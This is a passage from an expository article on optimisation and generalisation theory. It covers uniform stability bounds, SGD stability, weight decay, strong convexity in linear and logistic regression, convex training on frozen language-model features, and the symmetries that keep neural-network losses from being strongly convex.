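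Real training stops short of the exact minimiser. If the runs on both datasets reach ε-minimisers, the first bound implies that stopping early increases the distance between their parameters by at most 2√(2ε/μ). To guarantee that this increase is no more than 2G/(μn), we need ε ≤ G²/(2μn²), or 0.0000005 in the example above. Gradient descent can feasibly reach this accuracy on a strongly convex loss because its step count grows only with log(1/ε).

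### From stable parameters to test loss

If the parameters move by at most 2G/(μn) and no example's loss has a slope above G, the loss on any example changes by at most

2G²/(μn).

This is a bound on uniform stability, which Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002) introduced in *Stability and Generalization*. Their definition removes an example instead of replacing it, which at most halves the bound here.

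Uniform stability limits the expected gap between test and training loss. Suppose we train one model on the examples z₁, …, zₙ and a second on the same data with zᵢ replaced by a fresh example z′ from the same distribution. The first model's loss on zᵢ and the second model's loss on z′ are both training losses, and they have the same expected value because swapping zᵢ and z′ turns one into the other. The first model's loss on z′ is a test loss. The expected gap is therefore the expected difference between the two models' losses on z′, which by uniform stability is at most 2G²/(μn).

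The same number bounds the expected excess loss on new data. The exact minimiser's training loss is no higher than that of the best parameters for the whole population. Because those population-best parameters don't depend on the training set, their expected training loss equals their test loss.

We can check the general bound against the exact gap in the earlier example with +1s and −1s. The sample average has an expected training loss of ½ − 1/(2n) and an expected test loss of ½ + 1/(2n), so the gap is exactly 1/n. For θ between −1 and 1, the slope can reach 2, so the bound is 8/n. This is eight times the actual gap, but both shrink in proportion to 1/n.

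All this concerns the average over many possible training sets. For the one training set that somebody actually has, Bousquet and Elisseeff prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

test loss ≤ training loss + 2β + (4nβ + M)√(log(1/δ)/(2n)),

where β is the stability under removal of an example and losses lie between 0 and M. Even when β is of order 1/n, the last term is of order 1/√n. Part of that is unavoidable, since the training loss is itself an average of n random values. The rest can be severe. Take n = 10,000, G = M = 1 and δ = 0.05, with β = G²/(μn). For μ = 1, the bound puts the test loss at most 0.061 above the training loss. For μ = 0.01 the figure is 4.9, which is useless for losses that never exceed 1. In 2019 Vitaly Feldman and Jan Vondrák proved a bound that multiplies β by logarithms of n where this one multiplies it by √n.

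When the loss counts classification errors, its uniform stability can only be 0 or 1, because changing one training example can flip a prediction and move the error on that input from 0 to 1. Bousquet and Elisseeff therefore replace this loss with one that falls gradually from 1 to 0 as the model's score becomes more confidently correct.

### How the rate compares with 1/√n

For losses that are convex but not strongly convex, with slope at most G on a ball of radius R, Chewi gives the standard excess loss on new data as order GR/√n. Both the exact minimiser and a single averaged pass of SGD achieve this rate. Cutting the excess loss tenfold takes a hundred times as much data at this rate, but only ten times as much at the strongly convex rate of G²/(μn).

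Which guarantee is better depends on μ. If G = R = 1 and n = 10,000, then, ignoring constants, the convex rate gives 0.01, while the strongly convex rate gives 0.0001 for μ = 1, 0.01 for μ = 0.01, and 0.1 for μ = 0.001. Strong convexity helps only if μ is well above G/(R√n).

Weight decay connects the two rates. If we add (λ/2)‖θ‖² to a convex loss whose best parameters have norm at most R, the penalty raises the loss of the learned parameters by at most λR²/2, and instability adds at most 2G²/(λn). Choosing λ = 2G/(R√n) makes these bounds equal, for a total of 2GR/√n. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove a version of this bound that holds with a chosen probability. A penalty that shrinks with n this way gives only the 1/√n rate, because its μ is right at the threshold.

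The parameters converge more slowly than the loss. When the population loss is within ε of its minimum, with ε of order G²/(μn), the first distance bound implies that the parameters are within a distance of order G/(μ√n) of the best ones.

### Training with stochastic gradient descent

The bounds so far concern minimisers, however one finds them. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, analyse the training process directly. They compare two runs of SGD that start from the same point and make the same random choices of which example to use at each step, but train on datasets that differ in one example. They then ask how far apart the parameters of the two runs drift.

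With probability 1 − 1/n, a step uses an example that both datasets share. Both runs then take a gradient step on the same loss, and the curvature of that loss determines how the distance between them changes. Along a direction with curvature c, a step of size η multiplies the distance by 1 − ηc, so positive curvature brings the runs closer, zero curvature leaves the distance unchanged, and negative curvature moves them apart. If the example's loss is μ-strongly convex and η is at most 1/L, the step multiplies the whole distance by at most 1 − ημ.

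With probability 1/n, the step uses the example that differs. The two gradients may then point in opposite directions, which adds up to 2ηG to the distance. Writing δₜ for the expected distance after t steps, the two cases combine into

δₜ₊₁ ≤ δₜ + 2ηG/n for convex losses,
δₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 − ημ)δₜ + 2ηG/n for strongly convex losses.

The first bound grows by the same amount at every step. In the second, contraction removes a fixed fraction of the distance each time, so growth stops once the fraction removed equals the amount added. That happens at δ = 2G/(μn), the same as the bound for exact minimisers. For G = L = 1, η = 0.1, μ = 0.01 and n = 10,000, the two bounds develop as follows:

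| Steps | Convex | Strongly convex |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.0019 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.013 |
| 10,000 (one pass) | 0.2 | 0.020 |
| 100,000 (ten passes) | 2 | 0.020 |

Multiplying these distances by G gives bounds on uniform stability. For convex losses, longer training lowers the training loss but weakens the guarantee on the gap between training and test loss. Under strong convexity the guarantee does not weaken this way, so one can train for as long as one likes. The theorem requires more than the earlier argument about minimisers, because every example's loss must be strongly convex, not only their average.

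Without convexity, a step on a shared example can increase the distance between the runs by a factor of up to 1 + ηL. With a constant step size, the distance can grow exponentially. Hardt and colleagues avoid this by using step sizes of at most c/t at step t and noting that the runs are identical until SGD first draws the differing example. That typically takes on the order of n steps, by which time the step size is small. For losses between 0 and 1, their stability bound after T steps grows like T^(1 − 1/(Lc + 1))/n. With L = c = G = 1 and n = 10,000, the bound is 0.089 after 100,000 steps, compared with 0.0024 for convex losses with the same step sizes.

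This result applies to any smooth loss with bounded slope, including those of many neural networks, and it is the reason for the advice in the title. But it requires a step size that decays as fast as 1/t, and even then the guarantee weakens with every step. Weight decay lowers the growth factor to 1 + η(L − λ), so in this analysis it restores contraction only when λ exceeds L, the upper bound on the curvature of the loss without weight decay.

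### A flat valley

Suppose a model has two parameters, x and y, with x between −1 and 1. Two datasets share n − 1 examples, each with the loss ½x². This loss is the trough from the first section, which is flat along y. The last example has the loss |y − 1000| in one dataset and |y + 1000| in the other. None of these losses has a slope steeper than 1.

On the shared examples alone, neither ε nor g limits how far apart two minimisers can lie. Adding 0.0001|y − 1000| makes (0, 1000) the only minimiser, while adding 0.0001y instead leaves no minimiser.

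The two full datasets differ in one example, and their unique minimisers, (0, 1000) and (0, −1000), are 2,000 apart however large n is. The example with loss |y − 1000| has loss 0 at the first minimiser and 2,000 at the second, so there is no uniform stability either.

SGD takes a long time to reach the minimiser. If it starts from y = 0, y changes only when the last example is drawn, by η each time, and the two runs separate at an expected rate of 2η/n per step. This is the same growth as in the convex column of the table. Stopping early therefore gives a stable model here, although the minimiser is unstable.

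Weight decay with λ = 0.01 removes the problem. For n = 10,000, the minimisers move to y = 0.01 and y = −0.01. They are 0.02 apart, which is exactly 2G/(λn).

Moving the parameters along a flat direction of the training loss raises the test loss only if the loss on new data changes along that direction. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues construct a case where this happens. Each example switches every coordinate of the parameter vector on or off at random, with equal probability, and the loss is the length of the vector formed by the coordinates that are on. The best parameters are all zeros. With 10 examples and more than 1,024 coordinates, the chance that some coordinate is off in every example is over 63%. Setting that coordinate to 1 and the rest to 0 gives a training loss of zero and an expected test loss of ½.

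With infinitely many coordinates, such a coordinate almost surely exists at every sample size. Adding a small strictly convex term to the training loss makes its minimiser unique, but the test loss of that minimiser is still at least ½, even though 0.01 is achievable.

Adding (λ/2)‖θ‖² fixes the problem, and the minimiser's test loss then approaches the best possible at a rate of 1/(λn). This case also shows why a separate theory of stability is useful. The more common way to bound test loss is to prove that it is close to the training loss for all parameters at once. That is impossible here, because the two losses still differ by ½ at the vector above, however large the sample.

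Some of the distance bounds do survive in the trough ½x² if one measures to the nearest minimiser, because it satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality.

### Bounded slope and strong convexity

Several of these results assume both strong convexity and a maximum slope G. Garrigos and Gower prove that the two assumptions cannot both hold over the whole parameter space. The bound ‖θ − θ*‖ ≤ g/μ implies that the slope is at least μ times the distance from the minimiser, so it exceeds G at any distance greater than G/μ.

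The usual remedy is to restrict the domain to a ball that contains the minimiser θ*. Hardt and colleagues find such a ball for losses with weight decay of strength μ. Suppose the unpenalised loss is never negative and equals 1 when all parameters are zero. The penalised loss is also 1 at zero, so it is at most 1 at θ*. Hence (μ/2)‖θ*‖² ≤ 1, and θ* lies within √(2/μ) of the origin. Whenever a step leaves this ball, the algorithm scales the parameters back to its surface. This never increases the distance between two runs, so the proof of contraction still holds.

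With the restriction to a ball, G in the formula 2G²/(μn) can also depend on μ, because a smaller μ means a larger ball, which allows steeper slopes. The only general bound on G is L times the ball's diameter, or 2L√(2/μ), and substituting it gives a stability bound of 16L²/(μ²n). For L = 1, μ = 0.01 and n = 10,000, that is 16, compared with 0.02 if G were 1.

Some convergence proofs don't need a fixed ball. *SGD and Hogwild! Convergence Without the Bounded Gradients Assumption* (2018) lets the mean squared gradient grow in proportion to the excess loss, a bound that follows from the smoothness of the individual losses. Garrigos and Gower analyse the stochastic Polyak step size, which never moves the parameters further from the minimiser, so a slope bound near the minimiser is enough. Computing this step size requires knowing each example's loss at θ*, which is realistic mainly when the model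 can fit every example perfectly.

Stability is simpler to prove under weight decay because replacing one example doesn't change the penalty. The penalty cancels from the difference between the two objectives, so only the data losses need a bounded slope. Bousquet and Elisseeff use this for support vector machines, which are linear classifiers in a space of transformed inputs. The loss of a support vector machine has a bounded slope whenever the transformed inputs have bounded length, so the slope bound G no longer depends on the strength of the penalty, and the proof doesn't need to restrict the parameters to a ball.

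## Linear and logistic models: where strong convexity can be checked

In linear regression, one can compute the strong convexity constant μ from the data before training. This is harder for logistic regression, the standard linear classifier, because its curvature shrinks toward zero as predictions become more confident. The logistic loss is convex, but it is strongly convex only on bounded sets or with weight decay. The same checks work for the last layer of a neural network if the earlier layers stay fixed.

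### Linear regression

Linear regression predicts ŷ = ⟨x, θ⟩ from a feature vector x and minimises the average of ½(ŷ − y)² over n examples. Its Hessian is

H = (1/n) Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ,

which is the covariance matrix of the features if each feature has mean zero. Neither θ nor the labels appear in H, so the curvature is the same everywhere, and μ and L are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of H.

The curvature along a unit vector v is the average of ⟨xᵢ, v⟩², so μ is zero exactly when some direction v is perpendicular to every example. This happens when one feature is a linear combination of others, such as a total listed next to its parts, and it always happens when there are more features than examples. *The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper* (Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt, 2026) shows that two features are enough, using a regression that has infinitely many solutions.

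Near-duplicates leave μ positive but tiny. Take two features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.999, such as people's heights measured on two consecutive days. Then H is

[ 1  0.999 ]
[ 0.999  1 ]

with eigenvalues 1.999 along (1, 1) and 0.001 along (1, −1), so κ = 1,999. Suppose the label is exactly twice the first feature, which puts the minimiser at (2, 0). The point (1, 1) is 1.41 away, yet its loss is only 0.001. The data determine the sum of the two coefficients well and their difference badly. Gradient descent from zero with step size 1/L gets the sum right in one step, which takes it almost exactly to (1, 1). It then needs about 1,390 more steps to cover half the remaining distance to (2, 0).

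Adding weight decay turns this into ridge regression and raises both eigenvalues by λ. With λ = 0.1, κ falls from 1,999 to 21. The minimiser moves a distance of 1.4 to about (0.96, 0.94), which splits the weight almost equally between the two features, but the original loss there is only 0.0055.

Even when features are unrelated, κ can be large if there are too few examples. For many independent Gaussian features of variance 1, the eigenvalues of H lie roughly between (1 − √(d/n))² and (1 + √(d/n))². κ is about 1.5 with 100 examples per feature, about 34 with 2, and about 1,760 with 1.1.

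### Logistic regression

Logistic regression computes a score s = ⟨x, θ⟩ and converts it to a probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) that the label is +1 and not −1. The loss on an example is log(1 + e⁻ʸˢ), and the Hessian of the average loss is

(1/n) Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ.

The Hessian of the logistic loss is the matrix from linear regression with a weight on each example. The weights are positive, so the loss is convex. A weight is largest, at ¼, when the example's score is 0, and it falls to 0.105 at a score of 2, 0.0066 at 5, and about 0.00005 at 10.

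If the feature vectors have length at most 1 and ‖θ‖ is at most R, every score is between −R and R. On that ball, μ is therefore at least the smallest eigenvalue of H times the weight at score R, which shrinks roughly like e⁻ᴿ. Over the whole space, μ is zero because scaling up θ can push every weight towards zero.

The e⁻ᴿ bound assumes the worst case, where every example has an extreme score. In noisy data, some examples stay near the decision boundary and still contribute curvature. Chen and Mazumdar (2026), in *Finite-Sample Performance of Gradient Descent in Logistic Regression with Gaussian Design*, study standard Gaussian features with labels drawn from a logistic model whose true parameters θ* have norm r ≥ 1. A fraction of order 1/r of the examples have scores close enough to zero to contribute substantial curvature. The features of those examples have components of only about 1/r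 along θ*, and the curvature in that direction depends on the square of this component, so it is of order 1/r³.

Chen and Mazumdar prove that, with enough data, gradient descent from zero shrinks the distance to θ* by a factor of 1 − c/r³ per step, where c is a constant, until the remaining error is of order √(r⁵d/n). This error comes from the limited sample. Doubling r therefore takes about eight times as many steps, so the number of steps grows much more slowly than exponentially in r.

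The logistic loss has no minimiser when the dataset is linearly separable, meaning that some θ gives every example a score of the correct sign. Repeatedly doubling this θ doubles every score each time and lowers every example's loss, so the loss approaches zero but never reaches it. In the simplest case, a single feature equals the label, and the loss is log(1 + e^(−θ)). After t steps of gradient descent with a step size of 1, θ has grown roughly like log t and the loss has fallen roughly like 1/t.

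A very large step size avoids this slowdown. With a step size of 1,000, the first step takes θ from 0 to 500, where the loss is about e⁻⁵⁰⁰. In *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*, Gong and Li (2026) prove more generally that, on any separable dataset and for small enough ε, gradient descent with step size 1/ε reaches loss ε within C(log(1/ε))ᵖ steps. The loss may go up and down at first. So a step count polynomial in log(1/ε) does not require strong convexity.

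But the exponent p can be so large that the bound is useless. The exponent depends on how many dimensions the data span and on the margin, which is the smallest correctly signed score that the best unit vector θ gives any example. If the data span two dimensions, p is zero, so the bound doesn't depend on ε. If the data span 114 dimensions or more and the margin is 0.1, Gong and Li's formula gives an exponent above 200. They prove no lower bound, so the true growth may be much slower.

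### The price of weight decay

For logistic regression with weight decay of strength λ, μ is exactly λ, because the curvature from the data can be arbitrarily close to zero. The regularised loss therefore has a unique minimiser even when the data are separable. In the one-feature example with λ = 0.0001, the minimiser is θ ≈ 7.2.

When feature vectors have length at most 1, κ is of order 1/λ, so the standard guarantee for gradient descent is of order log(1/ε)/λ steps. *Large Stepsizes Accelerate Gradient Descent for Regularized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Marion and Bartlett, 2025) shows that on separable data, a stepsize of about 1/√λ reduces this to log(1/ε)/√λ, provided λ is at most of order 1/n². This matches the order of the guarantee for Nesterov's method, without momentum.

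Such long steps would normally make gradient descent diverge. They work here because the loss is much flatter near its minimiser. In the one-feature example, the curvature falls from 0.25 at θ = 0 to 0.0008 at θ = 7.2. The loss may rise during the early steps, and this is hard to avoid. Wu and colleagues give a dataset of two examples on which gradient descent, with any constant step size that never raises the loss, needs about 1/λ steps, up to logarithmic factors.

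These counts are for minimising the penalised loss. For the original loss, as Chewi showed, the count returns to order 1/ε with an extra logarithm. To derive this, suppose that we want accuracy ε on the original loss f, which is convex and L-smooth and has a minimiser θ* at distance R from the origin. We run gradient descent from the origin until it finds a point θ̂ whose penalised loss is within ε/2 of the minimum. Since the penalty is never negative, and the penalised loss at θ* is at least its minimum,

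f(θ̂) ≤ f(θ̂) + (λ/2)‖θ̂‖² ≤ f(θ*) + (λ/2)R² + ε/2.

The right-hand side is at most f(θ*) + ε if λ ≤ ε/R². For some convex losses, a much larger λ moves the minimiser to a point where the original loss exceeds f(θ*) + ε. For example, the penalty moves the minimiser of (λ/2)(θ − R)² from R to R/2, where the original loss is λR²/8. This is at most ε only if λ ≤ 8ε/R².

With λ = ε/R², the condition number is

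κ = (L + λ)/λ = 1 + LR²/ε.

The initial excess loss is at most LR²/2, and we need to reduce it to ε/2, so the step count κ log(initial excess/target) is about

(LR²/ε) log(LR²/ε).

For L = R = 1 and ε = 0.000001, this is 13.8 million steps. The bound for convex losses, which needs no penalty, gives 500,000 steps.

Allen-Zhu and Hazan (2016), in *Optimal Black-Box Reductions Between Optimization Objectives*, remove the extra logarithm by weakening the penalty in stages. Each stage starts where the last one ended, with λ half as large. It only has to reduce the excess loss by a factor of four, which takes gradient descent on the order of L/λ steps. The number of steps doubles with each stage, so the total is less than twice the final stage's count, which is of order LR²/ε. The method also converges to the minimiser of the original loss, because λ keeps shrinking. But the total number of steps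 still grows like 1/ε, or like 1/√ε if each stage uses Nesterov's method.

### When μ is tiny

A linear rate can be slower in practice than a sublinear one. Karimi and colleagues recall that Francis Bach raised this objection when they presented their work on the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality at a workshop in 2015. The inequality's constant μ may be so small, he said, that the linear rate is worse than the ordinary 1/t rate for convex losses for any reasonable number of steps. The objection applies equally to strong convexity.

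Take L = 1, μ = 0.000001 and a starting distance of 1, so that the initial excess loss is at most 0.5. The two guarantees for gradient descent with step size 1 are then:

| Steps t | Convex bound, 1/(2t) | Strongly convex bound, 0.5(1 − μ)ᵗ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.49995 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 0.495 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000005 | 0.18 |
| 16.6 million | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 30 million | 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

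After 10,000 steps, the linear factor is still 0.99, and the convex bound is about 10,000 times smaller than the strongly convex one. The strongly convex bound becomes the smaller one only after 16.6 million steps. By then both guarantee an excess loss of at most 0.00000003, and few people training a model need more accuracy than that.

Both bounds hold for a strongly convex loss, so one can always use the smaller. Bach's objection is more serious for a nonconvex loss that satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, because the convex bound does not apply.

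For linear regression, the strongly convex bound is also misleading about the actual loss, because it applies the slowest rate to the whole excess loss. A direction with curvature 0.000001 contributes at most 0.0000005 to the loss at distance 1 from the minimizer, so gradient descent can reach a low loss while barely moving along that direction. But after 10,000 steps, 99% of the initial parameter error along that direction remains, so a tiny μ still matters to someone who needs accurate coefficients as well as accurate predictions.

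### Training on frozen features

The last layer of a network usually computes a linear combination of features φ(x) that the earlier layers produce. If training changes only the last layer's weights, φ(x) is a fixed vector for each example, and the problem is linear or logistic regression with φ(x) in place of x. The language model Llama-3.1-8B produces 4,096 features, so a linear regression on them without weight decay has μ = 0 if there are fewer than 4,096 examples.

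*Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (Feng and Pilanci, 2026) applies this idea to preference learning, which uses pairs of responses with one marked as better. The method, COALA, leaves the language model unchanged and trains a two-layer network on the model's features in two phases.

The first phase trains both layers. Feng and Pilanci turn this into a convex problem by choosing in advance a sample of the on/off patterns the hidden units can take. The objective is the squared error plus a penalty on the lengths of the weight vectors. Because these lengths are not squared, the penalty does not guarantee strong convexity. The solver, ADMM, keeps two copies of the weights and updates them in turn while reducing the difference between them.

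One of the solver's inner problems is strongly convex with μ at least ρ, because it minimises a convex function of one copy, u, plus (ρ/2)‖u − a‖². The vector a is updated each round using the previous round's results, so this term does not pull the final answer towards zero as weight decay does. The guarantee for the whole first phase is still sublinear, with an error of order 1/K after K rounds.

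The second phase freezes the first layer and tunes only the last layer's weights, by logistic regression on the preference data. This objective is convex in those weights, but it has no weight decay, so it is not strongly convex over the whole space. Feng and Pilanci claim only convexity and prove an error of order 1/k² after k steps of Nesterov's method. Their theorem does not cover AdamW, the version of Adam with weight decay that COALA uses.

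In one test with Llama-3.1-8B on tutoring conversations, COALA used 18% as much computation as DPO, a standard method that fine-tunes the language model itself. Their win rates against a reference model were almost the same, at 40.9% for COALA and 40.7% for DPO. But the guarantee of a global optimum covers only the small network on top. If the frozen features don't encode the difference between two responses, no choice of weights for that network can recover it. Feng and Pilanci name highly nuanced creative writing as a case where this may happen.

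Frozen features can also be random. Daniely's proof concerns residual networks trained one layer at a time on data with a hierarchy of labels, in which harder labels are simple functions of easier ones. Each layer adds W₂σ(W₁x + b) to its input x, where σ is a fixed nonlinear function. W₁ and b keep their random initial values, and W₂ starts at zero. While one layer trains, the others stay fixed, and the later ones pass their input through unchanged because their W₂ is still zero. The network's output is therefore linear in the W₂ being trained, and the loss is convex in it.

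Daniely adds weight decay of strength λ to this W₂. The penalised loss is then strongly convex in that one layer's W₂, with everything else fixed, and its guaranteed constant λ comes entirely from the penalty. The proof needs strong convexity only to show that training can stop. Once the gradient norm g is at most λ, the bound g²/(2μ) with μ = λ puts the objective within λ/2 of its minimum.

The fast step count κ log(1/ε) does not apply here because the piecewise linear loss has no smoothness constant. The theorem also requires λ to be at most of order 1/n², and for 10,000 examples λ must be below 2 × 10⁻¹¹. The argument depends on training one layer at a time. If we trained all the W₂ matrices together, the output would no longer be linear in the weights, and the loss could be nonconvex.

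## Neural networks: proofs that strong convexity fails, and the exceptions

A neural network with a hidden layer almost never has a strongly convex training loss, because many different settings of its weights compute the same function. If the network has more parameters than necessary, the loss is usually not even convex near its minimisers. Strong convexity does hold in small regions around some minimisers, but the proofs require a network of exactly the right size, more data than parameters, or weight decay.

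### Symmetries

Take a network with one hidden layer of h neurons. Neuron i applies a fixed function σ to a weighted sum of the inputs, and the network adds up the results:

ŷ = b₁σ(⟨w₁, x⟩) + … + bₕσ(⟨wₕ, x⟩)

Swapping two neurons, along with their incoming weights wᵢ and outgoing weights bᵢ, reorders the sum without changing the predictions. The parameter vector does change, unless the two neurons are identical. Swapping two different neurons at a minimiser therefore gives a second minimiser, and a strongly convex loss has at most one. *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles* (2019) counts h! equivalent parameter settings for a hidden layer of h neurons. Five neurons give 120 settings, and two layers of 100 neurons together give more than 10³¹⁵.

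The same copies show that the loss is not convex either. If it were, any average of minimisers would also be a minimiser. Averaging all h! copies gives every neuron the same weights, and a layer of identical neurons can compute no more than one neuron can. So if the loss were convex, a single neuron would fit the data as well as h of them.

For ReLU networks, the loss is not strongly convex even in a small ball around a minimiser. The existence of copies does not prove this, because they may lie far apart. But a ReLU neuron uses σ(z) = max(0, z), so multiplying its incoming weights by any c > 0 and dividing its outgoing weight by c leaves the predictions unchanged. Starting from a minimiser, varying c traces out a curve of minimisers. The gradient is zero everywhere on this curve, so its rate of change along the curve is also zero. That rate is the Hessian times the curve's direction, so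 the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue.

Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, collect such symmetries for common components:

| Component | Change that leaves the predictions the same | Effect on ‖θ‖² |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU neuron | multiply incoming weights by c, divide outgoing weight by c | changes it |
| tanh neuron | reverse the sign of all its weights | none |
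| Two linear layers | multiply one by an invertible matrix, the other by its inverse | none if the matrix is a rotation |
| Attention queries and keys | the same | none if the matrix is a rotation |
| Softmax output | add one vector to every class's weights | changes it |
| Weights before batch normalisation | multiply by c | changes it |

Softmax, which turns class scores into probabilities, has this symmetry even without a hidden layer. The loss of logistic regression with one weight vector per class therefore has flat directions, although it is convex.

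Transformers have far more of them. Attention, the part of a transformer that relates positions in the text to one another, multiplies queries by keys and values by an output matrix. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) analyses grouped-query attention, in which several sets of queries share one set of keys and values. Each group allows two free invertible matrices, one for each product. With 8 groups and matrices of size 128 × 128, that makes 2 × 8 × 128² = 262,144 flat directions in a single layer. (Rotary position encodings, which many models apply between queries and keys, leave fewer choices for one of the two matrices.)

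### Two weights are enough

The two-weight network from the first section already shows the problem. Write a for its incoming weight and b for its outgoing weight, and leave out the penalty. With half the squared error as the loss,

f(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)².

With a ReLU, the loss is the same wherever a is positive. The minimisers form the curve ab = 1, and the Hessian is

[ b²  2ab − 1 ]
[ 2ab − 1  a² ]

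At (1, 1) every entry is 1, so the eigenvalues are 2 and 0. The zero belongs to the direction (1, −1), which runs along the curve. The determinant is

a²b² − (2ab − 1)² = (1 − ab)(3ab − 1).

The Hessian's determinant is positive just inside the curve, where ab is slightly below 1, and the loss curves upward in every direction there. Just outside the curve, the determinant is negative, so one eigenvalue is negative. At (1.01, 1.01), for example, the eigenvalues are 2.06 and −0.02. Such points exist arbitrarily close to every minimiser, so the loss is not convex in any neighbourhood of a minimiser.

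We can show the same result without a Hessian by comparing the loss at two points with the loss at their midpoint. The points (2, ½) and (½, 2) both have zero loss, but their midpoint (1.25, 1.25) has a loss of 0.16. The midpoint of any two distinct points on the same branch of the zero-loss curve also has positive loss, because the branch bends and the midpoint lies off it.

### Curved sets of minimisers

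Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2021), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, extend the chord argument to large models. If a loss is convex in a ball, then on the segment between any two global minimisers in that ball, the loss can't exceed its value at the ends, so every point of the segment is also a minimiser. The minimisers in the ball therefore form a convex set, so if they form a smooth curve or surface, it must be flat.

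Linear regression with more parameters than examples passes this test because the parameters that fit the data exactly are the solutions to a system of linear equations, which form a flat set. For a neural network, the equations are nonlinear, and their solutions generically form a curved surface.

The surface of exact fits is also large. *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (2018) shows that with d parameters and n < d training examples, the exact fits usually form a smooth surface of dimension d − n, because each example imposes one equation. The result holds for squared error and smooth activation functions, possibly after an arbitrarily small change to the data. For networks with r outputs, *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020) gives the dimension as d − nr. A network with a million parameters and ten outputs, trained on 10,000 examples,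 would have a 900,000-dimensional surface of exact fits. The theorem allows the surface to be empty, but exact fits do exist if the last hidden layer has more neurons than there are examples.

Liu and colleagues also prove nonconvexity directly from the Hessian. As in the first section, they split it into a gradient term, which never curves downward, and an error term, which is each prediction's error times that prediction's own Hessian and is therefore zero at an exact fit. With a single example, the prediction is slightly too high on one side of the exact fit and slightly too low on the other, so the error term changes sign. If the prediction's Hessian has rank 3 or more, at least two of its nonzero eigenvalues share a sign, so on one of the two sides the error term curves downward in at least two directions. The gradient term curves upward in only one direction and cannot cancel both,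 so the loss still curves downward in some direction.

With n examples, the corresponding condition is that at least one prediction's Hessian has rank above 2n. The two-weight network doesn't meet this condition, because the Hessian of ab has rank 2 and, with one example, the rank must exceed 2. The proof for that network uses the determinant instead.

More data removes some of the flatness, but often not all of it. Liu and colleagues say that models with fewer parameters than examples generically have isolated minimisers, with a convex loss around each. ReLU networks that train both layers are an exception. If we fit b·max(0, ax) to a million examples and the best slope is positive, the loss near the minimisers still depends only on ab, so the minimisers form a curve. Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, points out that the Hessians of trained networks keep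 many near-zero eigenvalues even when examples far outnumber parameters. The paper studies three-layer ReLU networks that classify points from k Gaussian clusters. In a nearby, more symmetric version of the problem, the Hessian at one family of global minimisers has only 2k − 1 eigenvalues bounded away from zero, or 29 for 15 clusters. Arjevani argues that the known weight symmetries do not account for all of this flatness.

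A model with a single neuron and no separate outgoing weight is an exception. In *Topological trivialization in non-convex empirical risk minimization*, Montanari and Saeed (2026) recall an earlier theorem for losses that depend on the parameters only through ⟨θ, x⟩. If the expected loss on new data has isolated, strongly convex local minima, then the training loss has such minima near them once n, the number of training examples, is at least a constant times d log d, where d is the number of parameters. Their own result requires only that n/d exceed a constant, but its conclusion is weaker. It shows that the expected number of local minima no longer grows exponentially and that all of them have the same statistical properties. In their simulations of a nonconvex robust regression with 200 parameters, gradient descent from 30 random starts reached the same minimum when n/d was high enough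 and very different points when it was not.

### One neuron too many

Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, show how abruptly local strong convexity can disappear. They study a student network that learns to imitate a teacher network. The teacher adds up k ReLU neurons with weight vectors v₁, …, vₖ, which have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. The student adds up m ReLU neurons with weight vectors w₁, …, wₘ. The inputs are standard Gaussian, and the loss is half the expected squared difference between the two outputs:

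f(w₁, …, wₘ) = ½ E[(Σ max(0, ⟨wᵢ, x⟩) − Σ max(0, ⟨vⱼ, x⟩))²]

All outgoing weights are fixed at 1, so the rescaling symmetry plays no part.

Suppose first that m = k. The only global minimisers are then the k! ways to match student neurons to teacher neurons. At each of them, every Hessian eigenvalue is at least

1/4 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.09,

so the loss is strongly convex in some ball around each minimiser. The theorem does not say how large the ball is.

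The curvature comes from neurons being active on different inputs. At a minimiser the error is zero, so the curvature in any direction is the expected square of the first-order change in the output. The curvature is smallest, and equals the bound, when two neurons move by equal and opposite amounts along v₁ + v₂. The resulting changes in the output cancel on inputs that activate both neurons, but not on the half of all inputs that activate exactly one.

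If the student has one extra neuron, each student neuron in a global minimiser is a non-negative multiple of some teacher vector, and the coefficients for each teacher vector add up to 1. Two student neurons can therefore share one teacher neuron in any proportion, which gives a continuum of minimisers. The extra neuron also makes it possible to reorder the neurons in any way by changing their weights gradually, without raising the loss. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) studies how minimisers connect in this way when a network is wider than the minimum needed for zero loss.

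Two neurons that share a teacher vector are active on exactly the same inputs. If they move by opposite amounts u and −u, the changes cancel everywhere to first order, so the Hessian is flat in every such direction. Only moves along the shared teacher vector lead to other minimisers, though. In the remaining flat directions the loss does rise, but more slowly than any quadratic. For every m > k and inputs with at least two coordinates, Safran and colleagues prove that near any global minimiser without zero neurons,

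- the loss is not convex;
- it is not one-point strongly convex, meaning that no μ > 0 satisfies ⟨∇f(w), w − w̄⟩ ≥ μ‖w − w̄‖² for a fixed minimiser w̄ and all nearby w;
- it does not satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality.

One-point strong convexity fails along a line of minimisers because the gradient there is zero. Safran and colleagues therefore also analyse the case restricted to points reached by moving each neuron perpendicular to its own weight vector. One-point strong convexity and the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality fail in this case too.

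The calculation is short when the teacher has one neuron v and the student has two. The loss has a minimiser at w₁ = w₂ = v/2. If both student neurons move from there to (v + εu)/2, where u is a unit vector perpendicular to v, the Hessian has an eigenvalue of about −0.64ε or lower, so the loss is not convex.

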